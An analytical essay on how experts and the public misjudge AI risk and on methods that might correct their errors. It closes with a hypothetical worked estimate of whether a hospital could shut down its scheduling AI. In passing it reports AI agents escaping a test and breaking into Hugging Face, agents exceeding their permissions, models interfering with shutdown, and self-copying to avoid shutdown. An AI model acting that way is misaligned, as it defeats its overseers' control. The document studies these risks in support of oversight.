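Forecasting skill let superforecasters match the experts' overall accuracy without specialist knowledge of most of the subjects. The educated members of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's sample did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, which would place them at about the 3rd percentile. This is the best evidence that experts forecast better than the public, but it comes from short-term questions, few of which were about AI.

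Nobody has scored the forecasts of safety researchers separately. Their knowledge should make them better at thinking of ways that a system could fail, much as car mechanics noticed more of the missing branches in a fault tree than students did. But they don't necessarily know how likely each failure is. They could find out how good their judgement is by predicting the results of safety tests on a new AI model before its developer runs them, such as how often the model will interfere with an attempt to shut it down. They would have an answer within weeks, and a record that others could check after a few dozen models.

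## Whether incidents, information and training correct the errors

A safety researcher who predicts the result of a test can learn from a wrong prediction within weeks. Most other people learn about AI's dangers from incidents, which are harder to interpret than test results because whether a mistake does damage often depends on luck.

### Near misses and hindsight

A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not. In 2008 the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments in which people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who, short of time and money, had made some questionable decisions before the launch. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that a fault appeared but did no harm because the spacecraft happened to be at the right angle to the sun. The rest read that the same fault ruined the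 mission. People rated the manager in the near miss much like the successful one and well above the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

It is reasonable to relax somewhat after a near miss. Suppose engineers think a fault has a 1% chance of appearing on each mission, and is equally likely to be mild, ruining a tenth of the missions where it appears, or severe, ruining half. The fault then has a 30% chance of ruining a mission where it appears, so the total risk is 0.3%. After it appears once without doing harm, the engineers should lower the 30% to about 24%. But they have also learned that the fault does happen. If they now give it a 10% chance of appearing on each mission, the total risk is 2.4%, eight times their earlier estimate. Someone who counts the mission as a plain success overlooks this increase.

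People's response to a near miss also depends on how it is described. In later experiments on hurricanes and similar hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer precautions when an earlier near miss looked like a disaster that hadn't happened, and more when it looked like one that had almost happened. An AI company could describe the same event as "our safeguards limited the damage" or "we were lucky".

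The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower version of this mistake in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets allowed for no damage to the rubber seals in their joints. Inspectors found damage after the second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied it and decided the seals still had a margin of safety, so the flights continued. Each safe return made the damage seem more ordinary. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed, and the seven astronauts aboard Challenger died.

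Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people become so used to departing from their own standard that they no longer see it as a departure. She concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed the rules, so stricter obedience would not have saved the crew. An AI company could similarly come to accept its agents exceeding their permissions if this happened often in tests and nothing bad followed. Outsiders would struggle to tell, since Vaughan relied on internal documents that became public only after the accident.

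When an event causes harm, people tend to judge those who failed to prevent it too harshly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after something has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people about a city that had chosen not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge, which could become blocked and cause a flood. By the study's standard, the city should have taken this precaution if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought it should have taken the precaution. Of those who also learned that a flood had followed, 57% called the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias made almost no difference, as 56% of those warned still called the city negligent.

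Yudkowsky argues that hindsight also makes people underestimate how much prevention would have required. To save Challenger, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the damaged seals, without knowing which one mattered. AI developers face the same problem before an accident, and will probably get little sympathy for it afterwards.

### Opinion after the break-in at Hugging Face

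In July 2026, AI agents escaped a controlled OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

Measuring whether the incident changed people's minds requires a poll question asked both before and after it. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. The closest match is a question about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll asked it in April 2025 and again in March 2026, for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and repeated it in September, about two months after the break-in.

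| Poll published | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Opinion worsened by 11 points in the year before the break-in and hardly changed afterwards. The later fall of two points is smaller than the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points. However, the question may not have detected a change in views about control, because someone could be alarmed by escaping agents and still expect AI to be useful in daily life.

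In March, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. In September, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that concern fell, because the September question was about a much more specific danger.

Reuters and the pollster Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative effect on society. In September, 39% said yes, the highest figure so far and three points more than in August. Both polls came after the break-in. If each had a margin of error of three points, the margin for the difference between them is about four (√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2), so the rise could be due to chance. Other news might also explain it. A researcher had left Anthropic that month over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and 69% of those polled had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development.

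Concern had been growing for years before the break-in, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which includes a survey that ended on 28 June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These different responses to three eventful years suggest that people's politics affect what they learn from the news.

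These polls therefore give no clear sign that the break-in changed opinion. A better test would be to repeat the October 2025 question on whether AI will become too advanced for humans to control.

### Correcting a calculation

Information can work better than experience when it targets a particular mistake. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through the United States.

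In one study, people guessed how many cases of the virus the country had had on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%. They had pictured the growth as close to a straight line, rather than simply thinking the virus was rare.

In another study, half the participants read a three-sentence correction before guessing. It said that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely than the other half's, and they were more supportive of social distancing (*p* = 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time). But the doubling time was part of the answer, so the improvement doesn't prove that people had learned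 to think about growth differently.

The last study dealt with this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Everyone predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead, but half also had to write down an estimate for every third day along the way. Those who worked in steps gave final estimates 173% higher than the others'. They also supported distancing and lockdowns more (*p* = 0.024), and a statistical analysis linked that support to their higher estimates.

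Lammers and colleagues report that the rise in support was unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large it was. A correction that nearly tripled people's estimates may have changed their opinions only a little. Better arithmetic also didn't guarantee a more accurate forecast, because the spread slowed in the following weeks. Anyone who correctly calculated that five doublings multiply the number of cases by 32 would have predicted too many.

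Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues think theirs worked because the virus was in the news every day and threatened people personally. AI is in the news too, but fewer people feel threatened by it, so the correction might have less effect.

### Arguments that change few minds

Field gave his AI experts less specific material, assigning each of them one of four texts at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with the nine statements about AI, including the one about turning it off.

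On average, the readers became slightly more worried, but the change was small enough that it could be due to chance. Only 87 of the 111 got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. They found Russell's text the most convincing. One reader, asked what was wrong with a text, objected that anyone with a scientific mind knows trends can't be used to predict the future, so showing that reader a steeper trend would not help.

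Lammers and colleagues corrected a calculation that had a right answer, whereas Field offered arguments on a question that experts still dispute. Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to change their beliefs, but experts who already know the arguments have no reason to change their minds when they read them again.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people months to argue and paid them for persuading others. Few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the discussion beneath it, several participants blamed the format. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a response and forgetting the details by then. The same participant described teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and thought many of their notes looked hasty. Another participant, who wanted to set up calls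 to discuss the disagreements, doubted that comment threads suited such complicated topics. Someone else wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

The Forecasting Research Institute later ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 people, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It still didn't bring the worried group and the sceptics much closer. Participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

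The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, such as through a large fall in population or well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40%. They disagreed more about when the harm would come and whether it would amount to an existential catastrophe, so a simple failure to imagine the danger does not explain their disagreement.

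### Four methods that might help

A better way of making estimates might change people's conclusions even if arguments seldom do. Davies and Roy-Stang distinguish remedies a person can apply alone from those an organisation builds into its procedures. The drawbridge experiment is a reason to prefer the procedures, since merely knowing about hindsight bias did not help. For most of their remedies, Davies and Roy-Stang draw on experiments about other subjects.

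Dividing 70 by a percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so something that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years. A forecaster can then write down the quantity after each doubling until the date in question. In the Swiss experiment on disease, people made much smaller errors about fast growth when they read a doubling time instead of a daily rate. Lammers and colleagues' results suggest that writing down the steps helps even when people already know the doubling time. No experiment appears to have compared doubling times with growth rates in forecasts of AI.

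The psychologist Gary Klein recommends that a team hold a premortem before adopting a plan. The members imagine that the plan has already failed badly, and each spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading their reasons aloud, so that nobody has to be the only critic, and the team revises the plan.

Klein says a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington showed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. But the experiment examined the explanations people produced and did not test whether they later proved right. In a 2010 study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if they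 were too confident to begin with.

People in the fault-tree experiments gave more weight to causes listed separately, so a long list of imagined failures could make a team too pessimistic. To guard against this, the team could also imagine that the plan succeeded and explain why. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that AI companies require developers to document several potential risks before choosing which safety mechanisms to work on. This would resemble a premortem, but they cite no trial of it on AI.

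A reference class is a set of similar past cases. The forecaster starts from how those cases turned out and adjusts only for clear differences. Buehler and colleagues, who studied late theses, tried a simple version in which students used their own past as the reference class. Among students who had to recall how long earlier assignments had taken and connect this to the present one, about six in ten finished by the time they predicted, compared with about three in ten of those who didn't do this exercise.

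For an ordinary AI project, the reference class could be earlier software projects of a similar size. For human extinction, the estimate depends almost entirely on which class is chosen. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies, none of which ended humanity, will start with a much lower figure than someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species. One commenter on the tournament thought its participants had disagreed mainly about how far to rely on such comparisons.

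**Training in probability.** Tetlock's colleagues randomly assigned some participants in their forecasting competition to less than an hour of online training. It taught them to look for reference classes, average different estimates and check their own past errors. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that over four years, trained forecasters had error scores, measured as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, 6–11% lower than untrained ones, a small but valuable gain for so little training.

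Training can also affect decisions. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge (2019) had 290 graduate students play a game that taught them to notice when they were looking only for evidence in favour of their beliefs. Some played before working on a business case, and others afterwards. The case, a disguised version of the Challenger launch decision, asked whether to enter a car race. Those who played first were 29% less likely to choose to race, the worse option.

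No published study appears to have trained people in probability and then measured their judgements of AI risk. General forecasting skill is not enough, since the superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Davies and Roy-Stang propose teaching with interactive tools that draw many possible futures for AI from a probability distribution. In experiments on other subjects, both this kind of sampling and graphs of probabilities improved people's estimates.

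### Checking a hospital's off switch

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI system to schedule its operations, and a manager says "we could turn this system off". All the figures are invented, but a real hospital could collect some of them.

The claim is too vague to check, so the manager restates it: if the system started producing harmful schedules, staff would stop it within an hour and carry on by hand, and no patient would be seriously harmed. Asked for a probability, the manager says 95%.

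Next, the manager's team holds a premortem and imagines that a shutdown has gone badly wrong. A nurse writes that a bad schedule would look much like a good one. A technician points out that the supplier runs a backup copy, which might take over when the main one stops. A surgeon writes that most of the clerks who used to schedule by hand have left. Someone else mentions that the system texts patients about when to stop taking their medicines, and that turning it off would not recall messages already sent.

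The team also looks at a near miss in March, when the system put two operations in one theatre and a nurse noticed only because she happened to know both surgeons. This is evidence that the hospital had no reliable way to catch mistakes, though the manager had taken it as proof that staff catch them.

The team uses the hospital's 12 rehearsals of working without its electronic records as a reference class. Staff kept operations running safely in nine of them. The team then estimates each of the six conditions for a successful shutdown.

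| Condition | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the problem in time | 90% | Guess |
| They work out what to stop | 90% | Guess |
| They reach someone with authority | 95% | 19 of 20 test calls |
| They stop every copy | 98% | Guess, based on the supplier's word |
| The hospital can manage without the system | 75% | 9 of 12 rehearsals |
| The harm stops when the system does | 90% | Guess |

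If the conditions are independent, the chance that all six hold is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 51%.

The chance could be as high as 75% if the failures tend to happen together, or as low as 38% if they never coincide. Both figures are well below the manager's 95%.

Four of the six numbers are guesses. Setting all four to 99% raises the result to 68%, and setting them all to 80% lowers it to 29%. The recorded figures are also rough, because nine successes in 12 rehearsals are consistent with a true rate from about 43% to 95%. Losing electronic records is also not quite the same as losing the scheduling system.

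The hospital can still use the table to decide what to do. Hiring and training enough clerks to raise the fifth condition from 75% to 95% would raise the total from 51% to about 64%. Making the technical switch stop every copy every time would add only one percentage point.

The estimates will also go out of date. If the system schedules 50 operations a day and that number doubles every six months, it will schedule 400 a day after 18 months, which might be too many for clerks who coped with 50 in a rehearsal.

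The hospital can replace some guesses with measurements by slipping an obviously faulty schedule into a rehearsal, with safeguards for patients, and timing how long staff take to notice it and stop the system. The manager should write down a forecast beforehand, to avoid misremembering it once the result is known. One success would prove little, because a hospital whose shutdowns work only half the time would still have an even chance of passing a single rehearsal.
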